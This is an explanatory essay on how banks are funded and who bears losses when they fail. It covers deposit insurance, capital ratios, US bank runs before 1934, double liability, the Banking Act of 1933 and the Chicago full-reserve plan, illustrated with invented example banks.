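# Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance and Capital Requirements: Who Pays When Banks Fail

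## How a bank is funded and who bears its losses

A bank borrows from the public, mostly by taking deposits, and uses the money to make loans and buy securities. Depositors can ask for their money back at any time, but borrowers may take years to repay a mortgage or business loan. In a bank run, many depositors ask for their money at once, and the bank can fail within days. Its borrowers may then lose their source of credit, and depositors at other banks may start to worry about their own money.

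Governments have relied on two main protections. Deposit insurance, usually provided by a public body that collects premiums from banks, guarantees that depositors will get their money back up to some limit. Capital requirements make a bank's shareholders supply a minimum share of its funding, so that shareholders lose money before anyone else does. Economists and lawmakers have argued since the nineteenth century over how much of each a country needs and who should pay when these protections fall short.

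### Three example banks

One side of a bank's balance sheet lists its assets, such as loans, securities and cash. The other side lists the sources of the money that paid for them. Part of that money is debt, and the rest, which belongs to the shareholders, is capital, also called equity. Three invented banks, each with assets of 100 units, show how funding can differ. The thin bank has hardly any equity, and the thick bank has four times as much. The bond bank has an amount of equity between the two, but it has also sold long-term bonds, whose holders cannot ask for repayment until the bonds mature.

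| | Thin bank | Thick bank | Bond bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deposits | 95 | 80 | 80 |
| Long-term bonds | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Equity | 5 | 20 | 8 |
| **After a loss of 15** | | | |
| Shareholders lose | 5 | 15 | 8 |
| Bondholders lose | – | – | 7 |
| Depositors or their insurer lose | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Real American banks look most like the bond bank. According to the *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2025* from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US deposits, the 4,336 banks it covers together had assets of $25.3 trillion. For every $100 of assets, they had roughly $80 of deposits, $10 of other debt and $10 of equity. Only about $0.20 of the other debt was of the kind that ranks behind the rest of a bank's debt. Companies outside banking borrow much less. Admati and Hellwig (2019) observe in *The Parade of the Bankers' New Clothes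 Continues* that a healthy non-financial company rarely has less than 25 percent equity, though no regulator stops it from borrowing more.

### Who loses first

If borrowers default and each bank's assets fall by 15, all three have 85 left. The thin bank owes 95, so its shareholders lose everything, and its depositors or their insurer must bear the remaining loss of 10. The thick bank's shareholders lose three quarters of their stake, and the bank stays open. The bond bank owes 92, so it is insolvent, but its depositors lose nothing because the shareholders lose their 8 and the bondholders lose 7 of their 12.

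The law sets this order. When a US bank fails, the FDIC usually becomes its receiver, selling what the bank owned and paying what it owed. According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, the receiver's own costs are paid first. Secured creditors, who have a claim on particular assets, are paid next, up to the value of those assets. After them come depositors, general creditors, subordinated creditors (lenders who agreed beforehand to rank lower) and finally shareholders. Each class must be paid in full before the next receives anything, and general creditors typically lose their whole claim. Separate rules for liquidating very large financial companies, published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, put unpaid wages of senior executives and directors behind even the subordinated creditors.

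The bond bank's 12 of bonds protects depositors only because depositors rank ahead of bondholders. Under the ordinary US Bankruptcy Code, deposits have no priority over other unsecured claims. If the bank went through that process, depositors and bondholders would share the shortfall of 7 in proportion to what each had lent, and depositors would lose about 6.

Insured and uninsured depositors rank equally. The FDIC covers up to $250,000 per depositor, per bank and per category of account ownership. Once it has paid an insured depositor, it takes over that person's claim and shares the proceeds from the bank's assets with the uninsured depositors. Suppose that 57 of the thin bank's 95 of deposits are insured and 38 are not, roughly the national proportion that the FDIC's figures imply. The assets cover about 89 cents on the dollar, so the FDIC loses 6 and the uninsured depositors lose 4. More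 often, the FDIC sells the deposits to a healthy bank, and by law it must choose whichever method costs its insurance fund least. If a buyer bids enough for all the deposits, uninsured depositors lose nothing.

US authorities must generally close a bank within 90 days once its tangible equity (equity without items such as goodwill) falls to 2 percent of its assets. The thin bank would reach that line after a loss of slightly more than 3. But the rule depends on how banks account for their losses, and accounting rules let them leave unrealized losses on bonds classed as "held to maturity" out of their equity. At the end of 2025, American banks had $207 billion of these losses, equal to about 8 percent of all the equity they reported.

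### Insolvent or only illiquid

So far the losses have come from borrowers who did not repay, but a bank can also fail when its loans are good. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, defines an illiquid asset as one that sells today for less than the present value of what it will pay later. Suppose that all of the thin bank's borrowers will repay, so its loans are worth 100 to anyone who can wait. A buyer who must decide this week, with little time to read the loan files, offers 90. The bank is solvent because its loans are worth more than the 95 it owes, but if all its depositors withdraw at once, it can raise only 90 and cannot repay everyone.

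The bank could survive a smaller run. To pay out 45, it has to sell loans worth 50, which leaves it with 50 of loans, 50 of deposits and no equity. Every withdrawal after that comes at the expense of the depositors who stay. Depositors can work this out, so expecting a run can be enough to cause one.

The other two banks can sell at the same poor price and still pay every depositor. The thick bank raises 90 and owes 80. The bond bank also raises 90 and has only 80 that can be withdrawn in a run, because its bondholders have to wait. The bondholders would end up 2 short, and the shareholders would get nothing. Equity and long-term bonds therefore absorb losses on bad loans and also remove much of the reason to run on a bank whose loans are good.

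During a run it is hard to tell whether a bank is insolvent or only unable to meet withdrawals. A low offer for its loans may mean that the bank is selling in a hurry or that buyers suspect the loans are bad. The authority that licensed the bank can close it for insolvency or for failing to meet withdrawals. When a bank fails because it lost capital, the FDIC typically has up to 90 days between the first warning and the closing to find a buyer, but it has far less time when withdrawals cause the failure. In the FDIC's experience, bidders make more and better offers when they have had time to inspect the books, so a run can make a failure more expensive whatever the state of the loans.

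### Capital and reserves

Reserves, which are cash and balances at the central bank, are an asset. Capital is one of the sources of the bank's money, so it is on the other side of the balance sheet. People constantly confuse the two, partly because bankers and journalists talk about banks "holding" capital. The Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion* quotes a bank lobby group, the Financial Services Roundtable: "Every dollar of capital is one less dollar working in the economy." That would be a fair description of cash in a vault, but it is false of equity. *Capital confusion* compares equity to a woman's $30,000 down payment on a house, which helps buy the house along with the mortgage lender's money.

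A bank with more capital has just as much invested as a bank of the same size with less capital, but shareholders have funded more of it. Money and Banking's *Understanding Bank Capital* adds that a bank can spend an extra dollar of equity on loans, securities or anything else it likes. A serious argument against high capital requirements is that shareholders' money may cost a bank more than depositors' money, so that borrowers end up paying more. That argument does not depend on any money lying idle.

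Cash helps a bank meet withdrawals. If the thin bank keeps 15 of its 100 in reserves, it can pay out the first 15 of withdrawals in a run without selling any loans. But cash does little to protect against losses unless the bank holds a great deal of it. Admati and Hellwig, who have campaigned for years for much higher equity requirements, give the example of a bank with $97 billion of deposits, $3 billion of equity and $15 billion of its assets in cash. If it loses $4 billion on its loans, it has $96 billion of assets against $97 billion of debts, so it is insolvent even though it still has all its cash. If it had instead raised $15 billion from shareholders and $85 billion from depositors, it would have absorbed the loss easily.

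### Two ways to measure capital

The simplest measure is the leverage ratio, capital divided by total assets. It is 5 percent for the thin bank, 20 percent for the thick bank and 8 percent for the bond bank. The objection is that it counts a government bond the same as a loan to a new restaurant, although the loan is much more likely to lose value.

Regulators therefore scale each asset by an estimate of its risk before calculating the risk-weighted capital ratio. Suppose they count government bonds at zero, mortgages at half their value and business loans in full, and the thin bank has 30 of bonds, 40 of mortgages and 30 of business loans. Its risk-weighted assets are then 0 + 20 + 30 = 50, and its 5 of capital is 10 percent of that. If it sells the bonds and uses the money to make business loans, its risk-weighted assets rise to 80 and the ratio drops to 6.25 percent, while the leverage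 ratio stays at 5 percent.

American Banker's *Bank earnings rise in Q1, though margins tightened* reported that the US industry had a leverage ratio of 9.15 percent and a main risk-weighted ratio of 13.91 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The weights had therefore reduced the banks' assets to about two thirds of their stated size. The two measures can also rank banks in opposite orders. At the end of 2025, the four very large banks that the FDIC classes as international had a leverage ratio of 7.95 percent, against 10.29 percent for the 2,427 banks it classes as commercial lenders. But the international banks had the higher risk-weighted ratio, at 14.98 percent against 13.07 percent. Either their assets are safer or the weights understate their risk, and a reader who sees only one ratio cannot tell which. The 2008 crisis gave regulators strong reasons to distrust the weights.

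### How the public comes to pay

The thin bank's failure left a loss of 10 that its shareholders could not cover. Taxpayers can end up bearing that loss in several ways, some much easier to see than others.

Explicit insurance is the most visible. The US fund held $157.4 billion on 31 March 2026, or 1.43 percent of insured deposits, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile First Quarter 2026*, and the FDIC reported that the ratio rose a further 0.05 percentage points in the second quarter. Banks pay into the fund through premiums that depend on their riskiness, so other banks bear the cost of a failure first, with the government as a backstop. But the thin bank's failure cost its insurer 6 on 57 of insured deposits, more than 10 percent. A fund of this size could cover losses at that rate at banks holding about a seventh of the country's insured deposits. Beyond that, it would need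 higher premiums or public money.

Governments also pay for bank losses they have not promised to cover. Lenders who expect a very large bank to be rescued have little reason to ask how much equity it has, and will lend to it at low interest rates. Their expectation is an implicit guarantee. It does not appear in government budgets, and its cost is hard to estimate until a government has to honor it. Admati and Hellwig argue that government protection of bank creditors, written or unwritten, "may well be what is really special about banks".

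When a bank is only illiquid, a central bank loan causes no losses. The central bank lends against the sound loans, the depositors get their money, and the borrowers eventually repay. When the bank turns out to be insolvent, the loan can shift losses from uninsured depositors to the FDIC. Suppose the thin bank has already lost its 15, and before anyone closes it, the uninsured depositors withdraw their 38, which the bank borrows from the central bank against good collateral. The bank now has 85 of assets. The central bank takes its 38 back first, leaving 47 for 57 of insured deposits. The uninsured depositors lose nothing instead of 4, and the FDIC loses 10 instead of 6.

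A capital injection is the most direct route. The state buys new shares in the failing bank for 15, bringing its assets back to 100 against debts of 95. Even if the old shareholders are left with nothing, the state has paid 15 for equity worth 5. It loses 10, as before, unless the assets later recover. If the old shareholders keep part of the bank, the public loses more.

An insured depositor at the thin bank has no reason to run even when there are bad rumors about it, and this is how guarantees stop runs. The depositor also has no reason to care that the bank is thin, so it can keep operating with 5 of equity while the public stands behind much of the rest. Economists call the risk-taking this invites moral hazard. More equity moves the losses back to shareholders. Admati (2024) urged this remedy in a comment on proposed US capital rules, arguing that debt lets banks pass costs and risks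 to other people and collect a subsidy for doing so. Banks mostly resist it because they receive the subsidy. Cochrane (2013), reviewing a book by Admati and Hellwig, repeats its finding that before governments guaranteed bank debts, nineteenth-century banks funded themselves with 40 to 50 percent capital because depositors would not lend to them otherwise. These banks still had runs, even with that much capital.

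## Bank runs and shareholder liability before deposit insurance, 1863 to 1933

In 1863 Congress created national banks, supervised by a federal official called the Comptroller of the Currency. Federal deposit insurance did not begin until 1934. Between those dates, depositors lost money in about four out of five national bank failures, so they had good reason to run at the first rumor of trouble. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) searched digitized newspapers from those years and counted 3,984 runs on individual banks. The bank survived in 2,074 of them, slightly more than half.

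### How banks and central banks stopped runs

A bank's simplest defense against a run was to pay everyone and do so visibly. Newspapers described banks bringing in cash by the truckload, often money that the owners or other investors had just put up. If that failed, a bank could suspend, meaning it temporarily refused to turn deposits into cash. No law authorized suspension, but bank examiners allowed and even encouraged it when they thought the trouble would pass, according to *Bank Failures*, a research review by Correia, Luck and Verner (2026). A suspended bank did not have to sell good loans at a poor price. It collected repayments as they fell due while an examiner went through its books, and it reopened if the examiner found it solvent. Meanwhile, its customers could not get at their money, and a local employer might be unable to pay wages. Of the 2,074 runs that banks survived, 639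 involved a temporary closure.

Banks in the larger cities also had a clearing house, an association through which they settled the checks they owed one another each day. In a panic it could issue loan certificates. A member pledged some of its loans and securities to a committee and received certificates worth up to about three quarters of their value. It paid interest on the certificates, and the other members accepted them in place of cash at the daily settlement. A bank that had $10 in cash and owed other banks $8 could therefore settle in certificates and keep all $10 for its depositors. If the bank later failed and its collateral fell short, all the members shared the loss, which gave them a strong reason to inspect one another. In 1893 and 1907 clearing houses also issued small-denomination certificates that the public used as money.

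In Britain, the Bank of England was a private company, but by the 1860s it was already acting as a central bank. In May 1866 Overend, Gurney, a large London dealer in short-term commercial debt, ran out of cash and asked the Bank for help. The Bank examined the firm's books, decided it was insolvent and refused. When the failure set off a panic, the Bank lent heavily to other firms that could offer good security, while raising its interest rate to 10 percent.

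Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, argued in *Lombard Street* (1873) that the Bank of England should commit itself in advance to lending in a panic. Economists usually state his rule as lending freely to sound borrowers, on good security, at a high rate. The central bank has to lend freely because firms that doubt they can borrow tomorrow will hoard cash today. The high rate discourages borrowers who do not need the money, and good security protects the central bank from loss. Security is also a rough test of whether a borrower is sound, though an insolvent bank may still own plenty of good assets to pledge.

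### The panic of 1907

The United States had no central bank in October 1907, when the copper magnate F. Augustus Heinze and associates tried to corner the shares of a mining company and failed. Depositors ran on the banks the group controlled. The New York Clearing House inspected Heinze's main bank, judged it solvent and agreed to support it once Heinze and the other directors had resigned.

The run then spread to the trust companies. These state-chartered firms took deposits and made loans much as banks did, but they kept far less cash, and most did not belong to the clearing house. The president of the Knickerbocker Trust Company, one of the largest in New York, had done business with one of Heinze's partners. On October 21 the bank that settled the Knickerbocker's checks said it would stop. The next day depositors withdrew about $8 million in less than three hours, and the Knickerbocker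 closed. J. P. Morgan, the most powerful banker in the country, had sent examiners to look at its books, but they could not establish in time whether it was solvent, and he let it close. When depositors turned on the Trust Company of America, Morgan's examiners decided that it was solvent, and Morgan and other bankers lent it enough to stay open. The US Treasury placed about $25 million with New York's national banks.

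The clearing house began issuing loan certificates on October 26, four days after the Knickerbocker closed. By then banks across the country were limiting cash withdrawals, and many kept the limits until around the new year. Customers could still pay one another by check, but employers who needed banknotes for payroll had to buy them at a premium. The premium reached about 4 percent, so $100 in cash cost $104 from a bank account. The Knickerbocker reopened in March 1908. Correia and colleagues searched seventy years of newspapers and found no run that received more coverage than the one on the Knickerbocker.

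Morgan's group was in effect applying Bagehot's rule, but it had to decide overnight which firms were solvent, and it had no obligation to help. The clearing house was meant to do this job. The historian Elmus Wicker, whose work Correia and colleagues cite, judges that it did so well in the panic of 1873 and poorly afterwards, because each member bank gave too little weight to the benefit to the others. The delay hurt businesses as well as depositors. Frydman, Hilt and Zhou (2015) found that companies tied to trust companies that suffered runs cut their investment and dividends. In 1913 Congress created the Federal Reserve to provide a public lender in the next panic.

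### Double liability

Under the national banking law, if a bank failed and its assets did not cover its debts, the Comptroller could charge each shareholder up to the par value (face value) of their shares. Economists call this double liability. A shareholder with ten shares of $100 par could lose the whole investment and then owe up to another $1,000.

When the thin bank from the previous section, with assets of 100 and equity of 5, loses 15, it is 10 short of what it owes depositors. If all its equity is par value, double liability lets the receiver collect another 5 from the shareholders, which cuts the depositors' loss from 10 to 5. This assumes the shareholders can pay. In *Double Liability of Bank Shareholders* (1992), the law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller studied the records of national bank receiverships and found that receivers collected only about half of what they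 charged shareholders. At that rate, the thin bank's depositors would still lose 7.5.

Macey and Miller thought the threat of liability mattered more than the money it raised, because an owner who expects to be liable for losses has a reason to close or sell a troubled bank while it can still pay its debts. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) tests whether such a threat changes how bankers behave. In New England in the 1860s and 1870s, a man's creditors could often reach the property his wife had brought to the marriage. New state laws ended this, but only for couples who married after the change, so two bankers in the same state could have quite different amounts at stake depending on when they married. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their equity, were more likely to keep bad loans going with new ones, and lost more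 capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest where the wife came from a rich family, as expected if the exposed property explains them.

During the Great Depression, some states imposed double liability on shareholders of the banks they chartered and others did not. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-chartered banks of similar size in neighboring states and found that double liability reduced failures by 30 percent. The result held when the paper used national banks, which faced the same liability everywhere, to check for differences in local conditions.

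Lawmakers abandoned double liability anyway. By 1933 thousands of banks had failed and depositors had lost heavily, so the rule seemed not to have worked. Shareholders who had just lost their savings in bank shares also had to pay more, though many had had no say in running the bank, and the liability made new shares hard to sell when banks badly needed capital. Federal deposit insurance seemed to make the rule unnecessary. Congress dropped double liability for new national bank shares in 1933, and a 1935 law let banks end it for existing shares from July 1937. Most states did the same. The 30 percent estimate suggests that lawmakers gave up something useful, but a system that collects half of what it charges can only supplement equity that shareholders have already paid in.

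### What failing banks looked like beforehand

Deposit insurance now stops many runs, so economists study the period before 1934 to learn what runs do to banks without it. In *Failing Banks*, Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) assembled yearly balance sheets for 37,361 US banks, covering national banks from 1863 to 1941 and all commercial banks from 1959 to 2024. About 3,700 banks appear in both periods and are counted twice. Of the total, 5,120 banks failed, 2,887 of them before 1935.

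Most failing banks declined slowly. Before 1934, they built up foreclosed property and used up their past profits for years before they closed. In the modern data, which has better accounts, the share of loans in trouble rose by 10 percentage points over the last five years before failure, and equity fell by 8 percentage points of assets. As losses mounted, the banks replaced cheap deposits with expensive borrowing, which reduced their earnings further. The bad loans were often made during a boom. Between the tenth and the third year before failure, the average failing bank's assets grew by 34 percent after inflation.

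All of this was in public accounts. Before 1934, a bank in the worst 5 percent for both solvency and reliance on costly borrowing had a 27 percent chance of failing within three years, against 2.5 percent for the average bank. Correia and colleagues also measured how well such figures ranked failing banks above survivors, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.86 before 1934 and 0.95 after 1959. In the earlier period, a forecaster who accepted false alarms on 10 percent of the surviving banks would have caught 67 percent of the next year's failures. But only about 8 national banks in 1,000 failed in a typical year, so for every 1,000 banks the forecaster would have flagged just over 100, of which about five would fail.

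Runs were common at the banks that failed. From 1880 to 1934, these banks lost an average of 14 percent of their deposits between their last published accounts and their closure, and a quarter of them lost more than 20 percent. Correia and colleagues count any loss above 7.5 percent as a run. They could predict failures with runs as well as failures in general, with a score of 0.86 for both. The score for failures with runs should have been much lower if depositors had brought down healthy banks at random, which the 1983 model of Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig allows. Still, a run on a visibly weak bank can be predictable and also cause its failure.

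### Would the banks have failed anyway?

Before 1934, receivers of failed banks collected an average of 52 cents per dollar of the assets' book value. The proceeds covered 75 percent of the banks' debts on average, and depositors recovered about 66 percent of their money, usually over several years. On the day the banks closed, examiners rated only 36 percent of the assets as good.

Some of the loss may have come from the failure itself, however. A receiver may collect less from borrowers than the banker who knew them, and a closed bank loses the value of its customer relationships. Correia and colleagues therefore ask whether each bank would have been insolvent if it had stayed open. Let R be what the receiver collected per dollar of assets, ρ the share of value lost in receivership, v the value of the bank as a going business, and ℓ its debts per dollar of assets. The bank was insolvent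 regardless of any run if

R × (1 + v) ÷ (1 − ρ) < ℓ.

Take a bank that owed 90 cents per dollar of assets, and set both ρ and v at 10 percent. If the receiver collected 70 cents, the assets would have been worth about 86 cents in an open bank, so it was insolvent anyway. If the receiver collected 75 cents, they would have been worth about 92 cents, and a run could have been what destroyed it. Nobody can observe ρ or v, so the answer depends on what one assumes:

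| Value lost in receivership (ρ) | Value as a going business (v) | Failed banks insolvent regardless of a run | Failures that were runs on solvent banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 81% | under 8% |
| 5% | 5% | 68% | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | 54% | 22% |

Most of the remaining failures were at banks that might have been solvent but had not lost many deposits. Correia and colleagues regard the first and last rows as extreme. They have a reasonable case for the lower end. Receivers needed permission from a court and the Comptroller to sell assets, and the median receivership lasted six years, so few assets were sold in a hurry. A bank that has been losing money for years is also unlikely to have a valuable business left. But zero is too low, because a banker's knowledge of local borrowers must have been worth something.

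In *Failing Banks*, an earlier version of the study, Correia, Luck and Verner (2024) treated a run as a plausible cause of failure only if deposits had fled, the receiver recovered at least half the value of the assets, and the bank's accounts beforehand implied no more than a 7.5 percent chance of failure within three years. More than 80 percent of failures before federal deposit insurance failed at least one of these conditions. Under much stricter thresholds, meant to identify runs on healthy banks, fewer than 0.5 percent of failures qualified.

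The predictability condition is questionable because a weak but solvent bank is exactly the kind that depositors would run on, and its accounts would look bad beforehand. The condition therefore excludes some of the cases that most need explaining. The recovery condition errs in the opposite direction by including too many banks, since many whose assets fetched 60 cents on the dollar were surely insolvent. The 2025 version instead bases its estimate on the solvency calculation, which is easier to defend, and gets a similar answer.

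Examiners at the time mostly blamed bank failures on bad local economies, loan losses and fraud. They named a run or a shortage of cash as the cause in fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures. But their classification is incomplete after 1928 and missing for 1932 and 1933, when runs were at their worst. An examiner who had to give one cause for the failure of a bank with bad loans would also naturally have named the loans rather than a run.

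### Runs on strong banks

Studies of failed banks leave out the banks that survived runs, but the newspaper records include them. Correia and colleagues ranked national banks by the strength of their accounts and found that a run ended in failure 59 percent of the time among the weakest tenth, but seldom among the strongest tenth. They also identified 53 runs on national banks that began with a false rumor or a misunderstanding, the closest cases to the random runs described in theory. Only 11 percent of these ended in failure, and the banks that failed turned out to be weak or fraudulent.

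Bankers often knew which banks were sound. In the German crisis of 1931, the public withdrew deposits from most banks, but Blickle, Brunnermeier and Luck (2024) found that other banks withdrew almost exclusively from those that later failed. A solvent bank that was losing deposits could therefore often borrow from other banks.

Even at banks that survived a run, deposits and loans fell by about 7 percent of the banks' earlier assets and stayed lower for more than four years. Weaker banks accounted for most of the decline. Runs on weak banks were followed by a fall of about 5 percent in a measure of city manufacturing, while runs that banks survived had no detectable effect on it. Newspapers reported runs on small banks less reliably, so these figures may omit some of the damage in small towns.

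### Crises without runs, and the case against runs

Banking crises can do great harm without a run. Baron, Verner and Xiong (2021), in *Banking Crises Without Panics*, collected bank share prices for 46 countries going back to 1870 and used large falls in them to identify banking crises, including some that historians had overlooked. Lending and output fell substantially after such crises even when depositors and other creditors had not panicked. When panics did happen, bank shares had usually dropped first, which suggests that investors had already seen the losses. Stopping every run will therefore not prevent severe crises if banks have lost their equity. *Bank Failures* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, cites research that found no case this century in which emergency lending aimed at troubled banks resolved their distress without other measures to repair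 their balance sheets.

Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz gave the classic account of the opposite view in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963). They argued that many of the about 9,000 American banks that failed in the Great Depression were solvent until frightened depositors withdrew their money. Friedman later called the Bank of United States, which failed in December 1930, a "perfectly good bank". But later historians found that it had grown recklessly, lent heavily on falling real estate and to its own insiders, and fraudulently hidden its weaknesses.

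Friedman and Schwartz were mainly concerned with the money supply. When people turn deposits into cash, banks have to call in loans and sell bonds, and the money supply shrinks whether or not any particular bank was sound. They estimated that it fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933 and argued that the Federal Reserve could have prevented this. Ben Bernanke (1983) added that when a bank fails, its knowledge of its borrowers is lost. Good borrowers then have to pay more for credit or go without. He found that bank failures helped explain the fall in output beyond what the shrinking money supply could account for.

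Neither argument directly contradicts the finding that most failed banks were insolvent. Correia and colleagues measure each bank's solvency by what its assets eventually sold for, and in 1931 those prices depended partly on what was happening at other banks. If runs elsewhere forced sales that pushed down the price of bonds and farmland, a bank could be insolvent by the time its own depositors ran, and the records would show an insolvent bank with bad assets. The receivership data can't separate losses caused by those forced sales from losses that would have happened anyway.

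The best evidence that emergency lending mattered comes from Mississippi, which is split between two Federal Reserve districts. The Atlanta Fed lent generously to banks facing runs in 1930, and the St. Louis Fed did not. Richardson and Troost (2009) compared the two halves of the state. According to Correia and colleagues' discussion of that study, significantly fewer banks suspended on the Atlanta side, and businesses there recovered sooner. Lending could not have kept more banks open if they were all beyond saving, so this result seriously weakens the view that runs only finished off banks that were already doomed.

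From the banks' accounts, Correia and colleagues could predict roughly how many banks would fail in most years, but the Depression was an exception, with many more failures between 1930 and 1933 than they predicted. The solvency records cover only national banks, which had about 80 percent of the banking market in the 1870s and about 45 percent in the 1930s. They leave out the trust companies at the center of the 1907 panic.

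In March 1933 President Roosevelt closed every bank in the country and let banks reopen as officials judged them sound. This applied the old remedy of suspension followed by examination to the whole country at once. Receivers of the national banks that failed afterwards collected 65 cents per dollar of assets, up from 50 cents earlier in the Depression, partly because the government had closed some fairly healthy banks along with the bad ones.

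## Deposit insurance and the full-reserve alternative, from 1933

By the time Franklin Roosevelt took office on March 4, 1933, every American state had closed its banks or limited withdrawals. The federal government had helped to cause the last wave of runs. Its Reconstruction Finance Corporation had lent to thousands of banks since early 1932, and in January 1933 the House of Representatives made it release the borrowers' names. Depositors took a loan as a sign that a bank was about to fail, and ran even on banks that had recovered.

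After banks began to reopen on March 13, people put about $600 million of cash back into them by the end of the month. Roosevelt had pledged that the reopened banks were sound, so another failure would have discredited all the licenses the government had just issued. Christine Bradley, in a history of deposit insurance published by the FDIC (2000), concludes that the government had no choice but to back every reopened bank. Depositors therefore already had an implicit guarantee when Congress began to debate a written one.

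### The state schemes that failed

Roosevelt opposed federal deposit insurance, and so did the American Bankers Association, which argued that it would reward badly run banks. Congress had rejected or ignored at least 149 earlier proposals. In 1932 the House passed a bill by Representative Henry Steagall, but it died in the Senate, largely because of Senator Carter Glass. Glass wanted a public corporation that would immediately pay depositors of a failed bank the amount they were likely to recover, so they would still bear any losses but would not have to wait for their money.

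Opponents could also point to eight states, most of them farm states in the middle of the country, that had passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917. Banks paid a small yearly premium into a fund and could owe extra payments, up to a limit, after a bad year. The states did not guarantee the funds, and none of the schemes capped the amount it covered. National banks could not join, and Kansas and Washington let state banks choose whether to join.

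Economists can compare insured and uninsured banks because they operated in the same towns. In *Stealing Deposits*, Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) compared insured state banks in Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota with national banks in the same states and with banks in neighboring states that had no insurance. Insurance raised a bank's deposits by about 31 percent and its loans by about 25 percent. It also lowered the bank's cash by 3.5 percentage points and its equity by 2.6 points, both as shares of assets. National banks in the insured states lost about 14 percent of their deposits.

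Nebraska and South Dakota both passed deposit insurance laws in 1909, but the laws did not take effect until 1911 and 1916, respectively. Deposits at their state banks jumped when the insurance started, not when the laws passed, which suggests that the growth was not just a boom that would have happened anyway. Insurance also made depositors pay less attention to a bank's condition. At uninsured state banks, deposits grew faster where equity was high and more slowly where the bank had lent out most of its assets or held a lot of foreclosed property. At insured banks, these factors made almost no difference to deposit growth.

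Most of the extra lending took place in counties where crop prices had risen sharply during the First World War. Prices collapsed after 1920, and farmers could not repay. As banks failed, the insurance funds ran short and issued promises to pay out of future premiums. Sound banks then left by switching to national charters, which reduced premiums further. Every scheme stopped paying during the 1920s, and depositors lost money in every state except Texas.

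The evidence that insurance made banks grow faster on less equity is strong, but the evidence on how much it worsened the collapse is weaker. Individual bank records mostly end in 1920, so Calomiris and Jaremski had to use state totals after that. They also cite Chung and Richardson (2006), who found no link between insurance and the overall number of bank closures, but did find an unusual rise in closures caused by mismanagement. Supporters of a federal scheme argued in 1933 that a national fund would be much larger and would not depend on the price of wheat.

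### The Banking Act of 1933

Senator Arthur Vandenberg got deposit insurance through Congress by keeping it small. His amendment set up a temporary plan, starting on January 1, 1934, that covered each depositor up to $2,500. The cap was a response to comparisons with the state schemes, and it left large depositors with a reason to be careful. It was also the most that anyone could keep in the Postal Savings System, a government savings bank run through post offices. Frightened savers had been moving their money there, and its deposits had more than doubled in a year. Almost 97 percent of depositors at national banks had less than $2,500, so the plan could give nearly everyone the same protection as the post office at a modest cost. Roosevelt threatened a veto until Congress delayed the start by six months.

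The permanent plan, due to follow in July 1934, was far more generous. It would have covered the first $10,000 in full, 75 percent of the next $40,000 and half of anything above that, so a depositor with $100,000 would have had $65,000 insured. Banks would have paid 0.5 percent of all their deposits, with no limit on the number of further charges. Under the temporary plan they paid 0.5 percent of insured deposits only, half in cash, and faced at most one further charge. The Act also barred Federal Reserve member banks from paying interest on demand deposits and let the Federal Reserve limit interest on savings, partly so that banks could afford the premiums. The government and the Federal Reserve Banks put about $289 million into the new FDIC.

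The permanent plan never took effect. Banks objected to the unlimited charges, and the FDIC argued that the larger guarantee would help only one depositor in a hundred. In 1935 Congress set the insurance limit at $5,000 and the premium at one twelfth of 1 percent of total deposits. The FDIC's chairman acknowledged that the premium was too low to build an adequate reserve, but said banks first needed their earnings to absorb losses.

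| From | Limit | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| January 1934 | $2,500 | Match postal savings |
| Mid-1934 | $5,000 | Show that the insurance would last |
| 1950 | $10,000 | Prices had doubled since 1935 |
| 1966 | $15,000 | Bring savings back to mortgage lenders |
| 1969 | $20,000 | The same |
| 1974 | $40,000 | Inflation and a large bank failure |
| 1980 | $100,000 | Help mortgage lenders as interest caps ended |
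| 2008 | $250,000 | Calm depositors in the financial crisis |

The FDIC originally described its purpose as stability and the protection of small savers, but from 1966 Congress raised the insurance limit largely to help savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made most of the country's home loans. When market interest rates rose above the legal caps, savers took their money elsewhere, and Congress hoped a higher limit would bring it back. In 1980 the FDIC's chairman told a House committee that $60,000 would make up for inflation since 1974. He accepted $100,000 on condition that Congress also reduced banks' premium refunds. The 2008 increase was temporary until Congress made it permanent in 2010.

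Calomiris and Jaremski (2017) put the original $2,500 limit at about $46,000 in 2016 dollars. The $250,000 limit is more than five times that. The original limit already covered nearly all depositors in full, so most of the benefit of the increases has gone to people and businesses with larger balances.

### The Chicago plan

In March 1933 Frank Knight and several colleagues at the University of Chicago sent Roosevelt a proposal that would have made deposit insurance unnecessary. Henry Simons wrote a longer version that November, and Irving Fisher of Yale became its best-known advocate. Under the plan, every bank would have to keep a dollar of reserves for each dollar of demand deposits. Separate firms would do the lending, using money raised by selling shares and long-term securities that nobody could cash in on demand.

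Under full reserves, the thin bank would need 95 of reserves to back its deposits, and it has none. In one version of the plan, the government creates the reserves and lends them to the bank. Over time the bank can sell shares and long-term bonds to investors and repay the government, which uses the money to buy back its own bonds from the public. The public then has more bank securities and fewer government bonds, and it still has its 95 of deposits.

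| | Before | After the government's loan | After investors replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Loans to borrowers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Demand deposits | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Owed to the government | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Shares and long-term bonds | 5 | 5 | 100 |

If every depositor asks for cash on the same morning, the bank pays out 95 of reserves and does not have to sell any loans. Depositors who know this have no reason to rush to withdraw. The lending business cannot suffer a run because its funders have no right to withdraw.

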